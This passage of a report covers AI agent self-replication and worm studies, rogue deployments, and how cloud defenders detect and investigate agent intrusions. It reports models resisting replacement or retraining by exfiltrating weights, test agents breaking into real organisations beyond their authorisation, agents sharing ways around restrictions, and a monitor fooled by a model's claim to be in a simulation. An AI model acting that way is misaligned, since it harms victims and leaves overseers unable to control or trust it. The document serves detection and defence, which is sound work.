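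Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable processors. This is probably the biggest thing their study leaves untested. Qwen3.5-122B needs two high-end AI processors and 119 gigabytes of storage, and few servers on the internet have them. The study's targets had no web application firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection. Each stored a login to the whole machine inside the web application, which real sites rarely do.

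### Spreading through a network

The next month, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reported a test with more varied targets. The team built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help, using an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one AI processor. They released it into an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines. Over 15 seven-day runs, it took control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, with some copies seven generations removed from the original. Because the agent sometimes rewrote its own code, the team checked each machine directly rather than relying on the agent's logs alone.

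The model kept making errors when Guan and colleagues left it to set up the worm's copies, so they wrote tools that did most of the set-up. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over.

In the main runs, all copies of the worm also used a shared pool of processors, so the worm did not have to install its own model. The researchers tested installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The main result is therefore mainly about copied harnesses, and the evidence on copied weights comes from those 32 attempts.

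Only five of the 33 machines represented servers with AI processors. Copies on the other 28 had to send their requests to a machine that could run the model. If defenders disconnected every machine running the model, the remaining copies would have no model to choose their next actions. Guan and colleagues' claim that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm therefore seems too strong. Finding five servers is also much easier than finding 33 assorted machines.

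In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic ask whether a worm could do without such servers. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At that speed a reply of a thousand tokens takes 43 minutes, and Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds of replies for each target.

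In the main copying test, Zhou and Freeman placed a worm on one of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to analyse its intrusion, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

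Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment had been "engineered to succeed". The researchers' software launched the agents, which were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small to run it. Zhou and Freeman had stated the limits themselves and described their result as an upper bound.

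Kurtzer is right that this test shows nothing about breaking in. Other researchers had already shown that larger models on better machines can do that. But nobody has yet demonstrated a small model that breaks into cheap devices, installs itself and directs the next attack from there. The warning about ovens and TV boxes is therefore a forecast, while the evidence about servers with AI processors is considerably stronger.

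### Would a model copy itself without being asked?

In the tests described so far, people told the agents to spread. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a Shanghai AI Laboratory test in which the task never mentions replication. An agent manages a service on a cluster of machines and has a normal operational goal, such as coping with heavy traffic. The researchers watch whether it decides to copy itself when the load rises or resources run short.

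*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), by some of the same researchers, uses this approach with goals such as balancing load and keeping a service running. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. But starting more copies of a program is also the standard way to handle more traffic, and the cluster software in the test exists partly to do this. An agent that makes too many copies in this setting may just be managing the cluster carelessly. That could still cost a lot of money and cause trouble, but it is weak evidence that the model is trying to keep itself running.

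*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's February update, added a more direct test in which the agent faces persistent threats of termination. The update covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It counts a replica as complete only if the agent has deployed the weights, the application code and the software environment.

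In earlier experiments, some models had reacted to threats of this kind. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers would replace them. In another study, Claude 3 Opus tried to get its weights out in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. Both experiments gave the models a specific reason to escape. The UK AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations by the end of 2025.

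The refusals in Air and colleagues' study are also some evidence, but they don't offer much reassurance. GPT-5.4 refused 56% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 10%. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs at the first hop, none at the second and 78% at the third, although the task was essentially the same each time. With refusal rates this erratic, it is hard to predict what a model would do in an untested situation.

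A model can also spread without having survival as a goal. The OpenAI agents took over outside machines in July because they thought it would help with a test. An agent might similarly copy itself if more copies would finish its task sooner.

### Could the copies survive?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closest to assessing capability, inclination and survival together. It examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and to non-public information about their monitoring. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

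METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Some of its evidence came from an exercise at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside the company, imagining himself as an evil Claude and looking for ways to launch such a deployment unnoticed.

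Unlike the copying that Air and colleagues tested, a rogue deployment inside a developer's own data centre starts with the weights and processors already there, so the agents can skip the parts of replication that are hardest outside it. But the developer owns the machines and can turn them off once it knows which ones the agents are using.

The assessment depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these limits, but they describe models from early 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

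There is almost no experimental evidence on whether copies can survive outside a developer's control. Guan and colleagues installed no antivirus software, active firewalls or other defences on their network, and nobody tried to clean the infected machines. They also deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide. Their results could therefore overstate how well a worm would survive against real defenders, and understate how well it would survive if its maker designed it to last.

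An agent could copy itself many times before an organisation detects it. Copying took Air and colleagues' agents 30 to 60 minutes, while the security company Mandiant has put the median time for organisations to detect an intruder at 10 days. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half the network, and Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to double in days.

Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days if nobody interferes, there are always more machines to infect, and defenders remove copies at random. The number shrinks only if the average copy lasts less than about 4.3 days (the doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If copies last ten days on average, their number still doubles about every five days. In practice, defenders should get faster after finding the first copy because they know what to search for. A worm that needs AI processors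 will also soon run short of targets.

Zhou and Freeman advise making systems harder to infect, but also preparing for a world where replicators "are here to stay" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). Replicators may persist on household devices that owners seldom update or check. This is less plausible on rented cloud machines, where a provider can delete the machine and close the account.

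Short-lived machines are especially unsuitable for hosting copied weights. Air and colleagues' agents took longer to make one copy than the median sandbox on DeepSeek's platform lasted. An agent that carries its own weights has to stay on servers with AI processors for hours or longer. Those servers are expensive, so their owners have a reason to notice when somebody else is using them.

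## How can such activity be noticed while it is still running?

The organisation under attack, the cloud provider renting out the machines and the developer of the model can each see part of what an agent is doing. They can detect it through the credentials, accounts and outside services it keeps using, without having to find any particular sandbox. But legitimate software does most of the same things, so even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. In most of the cases that companies disclosed in 2026, nobody noticed the activity until weeks or months later.

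### What the victim can see

A machine identity is a login that belongs to a program, such as the one a data-processing job uses to read its files. Most programs make the same few requests every day, so a change is easier to spot than in a person's account. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to look for machine identities that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". At Hugging Face, agents used a dataset-conversion program's identity to check its permissions, read stored secrets and request new credentials. Such a program rarely has a reason to do any of this. The security company Elastic has matched these steps to alerts its customers can switch on.

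Failed and simulated requests can also reveal an agent. Most of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered achieved nothing, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's reconstruction, said the agent had only simulated its destructive cloud requests, using an option that tests a request without carrying it out. Cloud audit logs usually record refused and simulated requests alongside successful ones, so a burst of refused or simulated requests from one identity can alert a defender before any damage is done.

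A machine under remote control has to collect its instructions, and many such machines call back for them at regular intervals. Defenders look for this pattern, although software that checks for updates also connects at regular intervals. The pattern is harder to see on short-lived machines, because a sandbox that lasts four minutes and calls back once a minute makes only about four connections. Defenders can see it only by combining the connections of many sandboxes that used the same login or contacted the same address.

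Outbound traffic to file hosts, paste sites and webhook services (sites that record whatever a program sends them) can be another sign. Elastic recommends looking for a program that encodes or splits up data and then contacts an unusual site. Defenders should also log name lookups, the requests that turn a domain name into an internet address. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a test in which the security company Check Point used lookups alone to get data out of a ChatGPT sandbox that blocked ordinary web traffic. OpenAI fixed this in February 2026. Swarm traces reports that agents also sent data out through lookups during the July attack.

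Traffic to a commercial model provider is a weaker clue because so many companies now use AI models. It could still reveal a copied harness on a machine that has no reason to call one. But it would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because the agents were running at OpenAI.

### What the cloud provider and the developer can see

A cloud provider sees requests to create machines, requests for larger quotas (limits on how much a customer can use) and the resulting charges. A sudden burst of new machines is an obvious but unreliable sign, because many honest customers produce one and an intruder can work too slowly to cause one. The Amazon training runs described earlier used an average of nearly 26,000 sandboxes each, while the furniture wholesaler's intruder orders one sandbox every four minutes.

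Comparing an account with its own past works better. If a firm has run two web servers for years and somebody suddenly uses its account to order 50 machines with AI processors on another continent, the firm's key has probably been stolen. A request for a higher machine quota is a better warning than an unusual bill because it comes before the machines start. New accounts have no past to compare with, which is one reason providers also screen customers at sign-up.

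The developer of a hosted model can see much more, including the agent's instructions, its commands and often its written reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI described a system that monitors the actions and reasoning of its internal coding agents and sends suspicious cases to people. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the system reviewed sessions after they had ended. A review at that point may be soon enough for a ten-minute coding task, but not for an agent that works all day.

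Watching models in use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks, which the company was using internally on a limited scale. OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model.

Developers also need to compare sessions, because a monitor that reads one transcript at a time could judge each one harmless and miss the coordination between them. For example, a note from one agent asking for a missing file looks harmless until fifty agents answer it. If an agent is running on copied weights, its original developer cannot see any of its sessions.

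### Joining the signals

Blocking domains and addresses with bad reputations would have done little in July, because the agents used reputable services. Defenders can't easily block those services, because thousands of honest customers share them. The agents also kept some of their commands on Hugging Face, and the company could hardly have blocked its own service. Lists of bad domains also go out of date when an attacker keeps changing services. Fast flux is similarly hard to detect because the addresses keep changing, but the domain name stays the same for a while.

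Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* summarises an intrusion that Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026 and thought an AI agent was carrying out. The attacker stole two cloud credentials and used them from 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a large and reputable internet company. It copied a database in under an hour. Investigating each address separately would have split the evidence 11 ways, but a search by credential would have shown unusual activity on both credentials. Elastic has an alert that looks for this pattern by checking whether one access token is in use from several addresses.

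When agents don't share a credential, investigators can sometimes connect them by their behaviour. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents made 14,666 edits under 3,103 names on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, according to TechSpot. They used the wiki to share answers and ways to avoid OpenAI's restrictions. Two outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity, Reuters reported, and OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

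Other investigators then looked for the same agents elsewhere by matching text and usernames from the wiki with those on other sites, or by looking for agents working on the same obscure questions, as Reuters described. One German researcher gave the data to his own AI agent and found new sites within hours. By 10 September, a group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of the finds were a handful of posts, many had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually could not tell whose agents had written them. Matching text can show that two traces belong together, but finding out who is responsible usually takes account records, which only the companies have.

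### Why a good detector is usually wrong

Suppose a cloud provider starts 10 million sandboxes a day, about three times as many as one unit of DeepSeek's platform handles, and a thousand of them are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious sandboxes and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others.

The detector catches 990 of the 1,000 malicious sandboxes. It also raises false alarms on 0.1% of the other 9,999,000, which adds 9,999 alarms. Only 9% of the 10,989 alarms are real. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, checking them all takes about 1,830 hours of work a day, and most of the sandboxes will be gone before anybody looks.

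A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that an honest sandbox that sets off one detector is no more likely than other honest sandboxes to set off the second. Before any alarm, the odds that a sandbox is malicious are 1 to 9,999. One alarm multiplies those odds by 990 (the 99% catch rate divided by the 0.1% false-alarm rate), raising them to about 1 to 10. A second independent alarm with the same catch and false-alarm rates multiplies them by 990 again, to about 98 to 1.

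| What the provider acts on | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Malicious sandboxes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 990 | 9,999 | 9% | 10 |
| Two equally good, independent detectors agreeing | 980 | 10 | 99% | 20 |
| The first detector and a weaker independent one (catches 80%, 2% false alarms) | 792 | 200 | 80% | 208 |
| Two equally good detectors, but a tenth of the first one's false alarms also set off the second | 980 | 1,000 | 50% | 20 |

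Even a mediocre second signal raises the share of alarms that are real from 9% to 80%, though the provider then misses a fifth of the malicious sandboxes. The last row shows why the signals should be independent. Two detectors that both react to heavy traffic will make many of the same mistakes, so a provider would do better to combine, say, an unusual login with an unusual destination.

Grouping alarms by account also helps. Suppose the 10 million sandboxes belong to 100,000 accounts with 100 each, and ten of them are malicious accounts. If the provider waits until an account has set off three alarms in a day, it will catch all ten and wrongly flag only about 15 others, provided the false alarms fall at random. It can then close the whole account, including any sandboxes the detector missed. Waiting for the third alarm delays the response by about half an hour after the first.

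False alarms tend to cluster, because a customer with unusual software will set off the detector repeatedly. In the worst case, all the false alarms come from about 100 honest customers. The share of real cases is then back to 9%, but a small team could manage the checks because there are 110 accounts to review instead of 10,989 sandboxes.

### How the test escapes came to light

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during tests built by Irregular, a security testing company. The models were meant to attack fictional companies in a closed environment, but the environment's machines were connected to the internet by mistake. None of the four developers has described noticing its model's break-ins while they were happening.

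Anthropic began checking its old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

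In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had overlooked. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs in all, so the first scan flagged more than a million transcripts for each of those runs, which made a second stage of review essential.

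Anthropic told Irregular about the first three incidents on 27 July. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also attacked a real website. Meta confirmed the following week that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" during an Irregular test, according to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, The News reported, and Irregular said it was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed.

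Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted those affected. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Much of this chain of discoveries began with OpenAI's decision to publish. Without it, Anthropic might not have searched when it did, and the other companies might have learned much later.

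| Activity | When it began | What brought it to light | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's test | 25 July | The institute's own monitoring | Up to 3 days |
| Gemini's three break-ins | May | Notice from Irregular in late July | 2–3 months |
| Agents on the German wiki | 11 May | Outside researchers in late August | 15 weeks |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | Anthropic's review on 24 July | 3 months |
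| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic's further search in August | 7 months |

*Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why Irregular's monitoring missed the problem. Such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The models were supposed to attack things, so existing monitors also flagged most of their legitimate work. But in the tests that were meant to be offline, a simpler check for connections to public internet addresses should have worked, because any such connection was a sign that something had gone wrong, whatever the model was doing. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 outside targets.

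The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alert that arrived several hours late could still have stopped some of the damage.

The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access for a test, but its monitoring still detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began. The institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. It later identified 19 events in which models had exceeded their authorisation, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

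The fastest response came from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package there, and PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. PyPI did not know that an AI agent had uploaded the package, and the agent went on to use credentials it had stolen from one of those systems.

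When Anthropic later tested its newer monitors on these incidents, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI case, because Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors should therefore check an agent's actions as well as its stated reasons. These results are encouraging, but a known incident is easier to recognise than a new one.

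### Traps for agents

Defenders can set traps for intruders, such as honeypots (fake systems) and planted credentials (fake logins left where an intruder might find them). Nobody has a legitimate reason to use either, so these traps can have a very low false-alarm rate. In the cloud provider's case, suppose a trap caught only 20% of the malicious sandboxes but raised a false alarm on just one honest sandbox in a million. It would produce 200 real alarms and 10 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be real, compared with 9% for the detector that catches almost everything.

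Planting fake credentials might have worked well in July, when an agent found 14 real ones in a public dataset the day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had put a fake one there too, an attempt to use it would have raised an alarm while there was still time to replace the real ones. Gemini also used credentials from a public repository in two of its three break-ins. If defenders put a different fake credential in each place, they also learn where the intruder has been.

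A fake login planted as a trap in a private store of secrets should produce fewer false alarms than one in a public place, because security companies routinely scan public files and may test any login they find. The trap raises an alarm only when somebody tries to use the login, so it will not detect an agent that only reads the store.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), from Palisade Research, also describes traps built specifically for AI agents. The researchers set up fake servers containing hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a simple script would ignore. They also measured how quickly the visitor replied, to tell models from people. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and identified eight possible AI agents.

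If each of those agents had made one attempt, a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would also have produced more than 8,000 false alarms. Reworr and Volkov could not measure how many agents they had missed, because they had no independent way of knowing which visitors were agents. An agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have looked like any other visitor. Agents are almost certainly a larger share of attackers now than then.

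*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a system that puts similar instructions in decoy services to disrupt an attacking agent. It worked more than 95% of the time against the agents tested, but that figure doesn't measure how often the system would mistake a person or a script for an agent. Developers have since trained newer models to resist hidden instructions, so the same traps may work less well today.

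### Telling agents from people and scripts

Hugging Face's responders noticed other signs that they were not dealing with a person. Elastic lists several, including repeats of actions that had already succeeded, a malformed command after a skilled move, and searches for terms from a benchmark. Repetition can mean that several agents are working in parallel, or that one agent has lost track of what it has done.

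None of these signs is reliable alone, because badly written scripts also repeat themselves and people also make typing errors. Elastic recommends using the signs as context for stronger evidence, such as the theft of a credential, and not as grounds for automatic blocking. It gives no error rates.

A responder should revoke a stolen key whether a person or an AI agent is using it. Knowing that the user is an agent mainly affects what to do next. The responder should search for other sessions using different keys, and has less time to act because an agent can work without breaks.

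## What evidence survives when the machine has been deleted?

Deleting a cloud machine destroys its memory, its running programs and usually its disk. Other systems hold records of who ordered the machine, which logins it used and what it cost, so investigators can usually show that it existed and who was paying for it. They can learn much more if somebody switched on detailed logging before the intrusion, but most of these logs are off by default.

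### What disappears first

Investigators try to collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. RFC 3227, a guideline from 2002, starts with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory and the list of running programs, temporary files, the disk, and then logs on other machines. The disk of a seized office computer can still be copied weeks later, but on a short-lived cloud machine, everything from the registers to the disk can disappear in the same second. A responder has to copy it before then or rely on other people's records.

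How much the machine's deletion matters depends on how the agent was running. If it ran in a hosted session, the developer's transcripts remain after the sandbox is deleted. If it ran on a copied harness, the sandbox may have held the only complete set of the agent's instructions, keys and recent commands outside the operator's own storage.

*NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Science Challenges*, by Herman, Iorga and colleagues, lists 62 obstacles to investigating crimes and intrusions in the cloud. Several are especially relevant to short-lived machines, such as collecting volatile data, matching timestamps from different systems, and recovering deleted data from hardware that many customers share. Others would remain even if machines lasted for years. For example, a cloud login does not identify a physical person, and it is easy to invent an identity online.

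A follow-up, Herman, Iorga and colleagues' *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* (2024), pairs each of the 62 obstacles with each of 347 functions of a cloud system and assesses whether removing the obstacle would make the function easier to investigate. A company can use these assessments to decide what to log before an incident. They are less useful during one, and they don't show how often investigators recover the evidence. Herman and colleagues also point out that making a system easier to investigate can make it more expensive to run and less private.

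### The records that remain

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure keep a basic control-plane log for customers by default. It records who created, changed or deleted a machine or a permission, and when. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, customers cannot turn Google's log off. According to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, customers cannot change or delete entries in Azure's log. That log is the only place where Azure records who created a resource. An intruder who takes over an account can therefore delete a machine but not the entry for its creation, which stays until it expires.

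| Record | What it can prove | Who holds it | On by default? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS event history | Which login created, changed or deleted something | AWS, for the account's owner | Yes | 90 days |
| Google Cloud Admin Activity log | The same | Google, for the account's owner | Yes | 400 days |
| Azure activity log | The same | Microsoft, for the account's owner | Yes | 90 days |
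| Google Cloud Data Access log | Which login read or changed data | Google, for the account's owner | No, with one exception | 30 days unless the customer changes it |
| Kubernetes audit log | Who started or changed containers in a cluster | Whoever runs the cluster | No | As long as the operator chooses |
| Network flow records | Which addresses exchanged data, when and how much | The network's owner | No | 30 days on Google Cloud unless changed; elsewhere, the customer chooses |
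| Microsoft Entra identity logs | Who logged in | Microsoft, for the customer | Yes | 7–30 days, depending on the licence |
| Billing records | What an account used and who paid | The provider and its customer | Yes | Usually years, for tax and accounting |
| Stored images and snapshots | What software or data a machine had when somebody saved it | The account's owner or an image library | No | Until somebody deletes them |

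Who holds the logs matters as much as how long they are kept. If an intruder rents sandboxes with its own account, the provider has that account's logs and payment details, and the victim has no right to read the logs.

Logs of who read data are usually off by default. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a free log that covers only management events, such as the creation of a machine. Microsoft does not by default collect the logs that show somebody fetching a secret from a key store. Google leaves its data-access logs off by default except for BigQuery, its data-analysis service. A company that never changed these settings could prove that an intruder had created a new key, but might be unable to tell which customers' data the intruder had copied.

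Public storage is another gap in the evidence. Google Cloud writes no audit logs for resources that a customer has opened to everyone. If agents left messages for each other in a public folder there, the audit logs would not show who had collected them.

If a company runs its own cluster, the cloud provider's log may also omit the containers and record only the servers they run on. To trace the containers, investigators need the audit log of Kubernetes, the most widely used software for running containers across a cluster. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that the software writes no audit log until the operator supplies a file of rules. Amazon's managed version also has its logs off by default, according to AWS's *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs*. Turning them on after an intrusion may be too late, because customers cannot export server logs that the cluster has already replaced.

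A very busy cluster can lose audit log entries even with logging on. When Kubernetes sends its audit log to another system, the default settings allow ten batches of 400 events a second and a buffer of 10,000 events. A cluster that produced 5,000 events a second would fill the buffer in about ten seconds and then start to drop events. Operators can instead make the cluster wait for each entry to be sent, which is less likely to lose evidence but slows the cluster down.

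### What network records miss

A flow record of network traffic lists the two addresses, the times and the amount of data, but not the contents. AWS's *Flow log records* shows that customers can also include the identity of the machine or container, though the standard format leaves both out. Including them is especially important for short-lived machines, because a provider may give the same internal address to a different machine a few minutes later.

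Flow records may not show the name lookups that agents used to send out data in July. AWS's *Flow log limitations* lists lookups through Amazon's own name server among the traffic that flow records omit. Flow records also leave out a machine's requests to the internal service that supplies its credentials, and traffic through one type of network gateway if the customer deletes the gateway within minutes.

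Google Cloud's records of network connections are only a sample. According to its *VPC Flow Logs*, a connection is more likely to be recorded the more packets (small units of data) it carries, and customers cannot control the main sampling rate. One way of setting up the logs also discards half of the resulting entries by default. An agent that copies a large database will probably appear in the logs, but one that fetches a short command from a paste site may not, so a missing record is weak evidence that nothing happened.

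Azure collects its current flow logs at one-minute intervals, according to Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs*. Microsoft's *Migrate from network security group flow logs to virtual network flow logs* says that customers have been unable to create the older type since June 2025, but that existing records remain in storage. An investigator looking into an old intrusion may need to search both types of log.

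### Ninety days is often too short

Several of the 2026 incidents were discovered after the default 90-day AWS and Azure logs would have expired. When Anthropic found its January incident in August, a victim with only those logs would have had no control-plane entries from the time of the attack. Google's 400-day log would still have had them. Anthropic found the April incident on 24 July, when a 90-day log went back only to 25 April.

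Login records may expire even sooner. Microsoft keeps those in Entra, its identity service, for as little as seven days, while Mandiant reports a median of ten days to detect an intruder. On the plan with the shortest retention, a typical victim would lose the record of the intruder's first login before detecting the intruder.

Customers can fix this cheaply by copying the logs elsewhere as they arrive. Microsoft lets customers keep exported activity logs for up to 12 years and charges for storage only after the first 90 days. On AWS, customers have to set up a separate, continuing record. That record is also easier to search than the free history, where each search covers one account in one region and can filter by only one attribute besides time. An investigator who has only the free history and doesn't know where an intruder started machines has to search region by region.

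### Counting machines that nobody saved

Another source of evidence is an inventory scan, which lists all the machines in an account at one moment. Companies run these scans to track costs and find unpatched software, and often keep the results.

Suppose a company scans once an hour and an intruder's sandboxes each live for six minutes. A sandbox that starts at a random time has a 6 in 60, or 10%, chance of being there when the scan runs. If the intruder starts 100 of them at independent random times, the company will find about ten. The chance that it finds none is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Even with only 29 sandboxes, the company would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

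The company can also use the scans to estimate roughly how many sandboxes there were. If each sandbox had a 10% chance of appearing in a scan and ten appeared, the estimate is about 100, with a standard error of about 30. The company can then say that it had a large fleet in its account, even if it has no disk or memory from any of the machines.

The scans are less reliable when sandboxes have shorter lives. If each sandbox lasts one minute, it has a 1 in 60 chance of being found, but the scans would still find at least one of the 100 about 81% of the time. The assumption that sandboxes start independently matters more than how long they last. If all 100 six-minute sandboxes started together, the scans would find either all of them or none, and would find none 90% of the time.

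The furniture wholesaler's intruder breaks this assumption differently, by running four-minute sandboxes one after another without a gap. If the provider scanned every hour, each scan would find exactly one sandbox, and a day of scans would find 24 of the 360. Anyone who looked only at the number of machines would conclude that the customer had one small machine running all day. The machine identifiers would be different in every scan, so the provider has to save those too.

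A control-plane log is better than a scan because it can record every creation. Scans are most useful when the log has expired or nobody turned on logging in a cluster.

### Preserving a machine, step by step

If the intruder had also used the stolen key to start a virtual machine in the wholesaler's own cloud account, the wholesaler could have preserved that machine itself.

The responder should first make sure that nothing deletes the machine, by cancelling any timer and removing the machine from any group that a scaling program manages. These programs often replace machines that stop responding, as this one will when it is cut off from the network. The responder can then change the network rules so that only the investigation team can connect. On AWS, open connections can survive the change, so the responder needs to check that traffic has stopped. Shutting the machine down would also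 isolate it, but would erase its memory.

It makes sense to request a snapshot of the disk before capturing memory, even though the order of volatility puts memory before disk, because the snapshot takes a single control-plane request and doesn't disturb the machine. Capturing a virtual machine's memory usually involves running a program inside the machine, which overwrites a little of the memory and may leave traces on the disk. The snapshot will miss anything not yet written to the disk, and on AWS it leaves out disks built into the physical server.

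Containers can be easier to preserve because Kubernetes has a checkpoint feature that saves a container's memory and state to a file while the container keeps running. An investigator can later restore the copy somewhere isolated and examine it. The file may contain every password and key the container was using, so it needs at least as much protection as the original. With ordinary serverless functions, customers cannot copy the underlying machine and have to depend on their own logs or on the provider.

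The responder then copies the logs to an account with separate logins, preferably into storage that nobody can empty before a set date. Google Cloud offers this lock on log stores that customers create themselves. Separate logins matter because an intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete an exported copy, even if the provider's original is safe.

As each copy arrives, the responder records its hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the copy since. It doesn't show that the original file was accurate, and an agent that controlled the machine could have falsified it. For logs, Herman and colleagues suggest a tool that checks files against digitally signed hashes. The tool can reveal that somebody deleted or changed entries, but it cannot restore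 them.

The last step is to build a timeline, which investigators should organise by credential rather than by machine or address. In the wholesaler's case, the log might show that the stolen key was used to create a second key at 09:52. The wholesaler revokes the stolen key at 10:15, and at 10:21 a request made with the second key reads customer tables from a previously unseen address. That request would look like a new intruder in a timeline sorted by address, but sorting by credential connects it to the stolen key through the 09:52 entry. The investigator lists every action taken with the stolen key, picks out any credentials created with it, and does the same for each of those until no new ones appear.

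Google Cloud also replaces the address with a generic label when a request comes from another organisation's Google machine that has no public address. Times in an AWS flow record can be up to 60 seconds late. When a new sandbox starts every four minutes, an investigator could therefore match a connection to the wrong sandbox.

### Saving evidence without leaving the intruder in

While a victim's data is still leaving, it is usually a mistake for responders to delay cutting off an intruder so they can watch it or copy its machine. If the wholesaler's intruder copies 2,000 customer records a minute, waiting 20 minutes for a memory capture lets it take another 40,000. Revoking the key stops the copying without erasing the logs or the sandbox's memory, although the agent might react by deleting its files.

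Waiting to revoke access has some value, because an intruder that still has access may reveal other keys or machines. But revoking keys one at a time can alert the intruder and prompt it to switch to another. Responders who already know of several credentials should therefore revoke them all at once, then immediately check the control-plane log for new credentials.

A sandbox provider can avoid the conflict by pausing the machine, if its platform can save the memory. But a person will rarely manage this before a four-minute sandbox expires, and log delays make it harder. Microsoft says activity log entries usually appear 3 to 20 minutes after the event, when the sandbox may already be gone.

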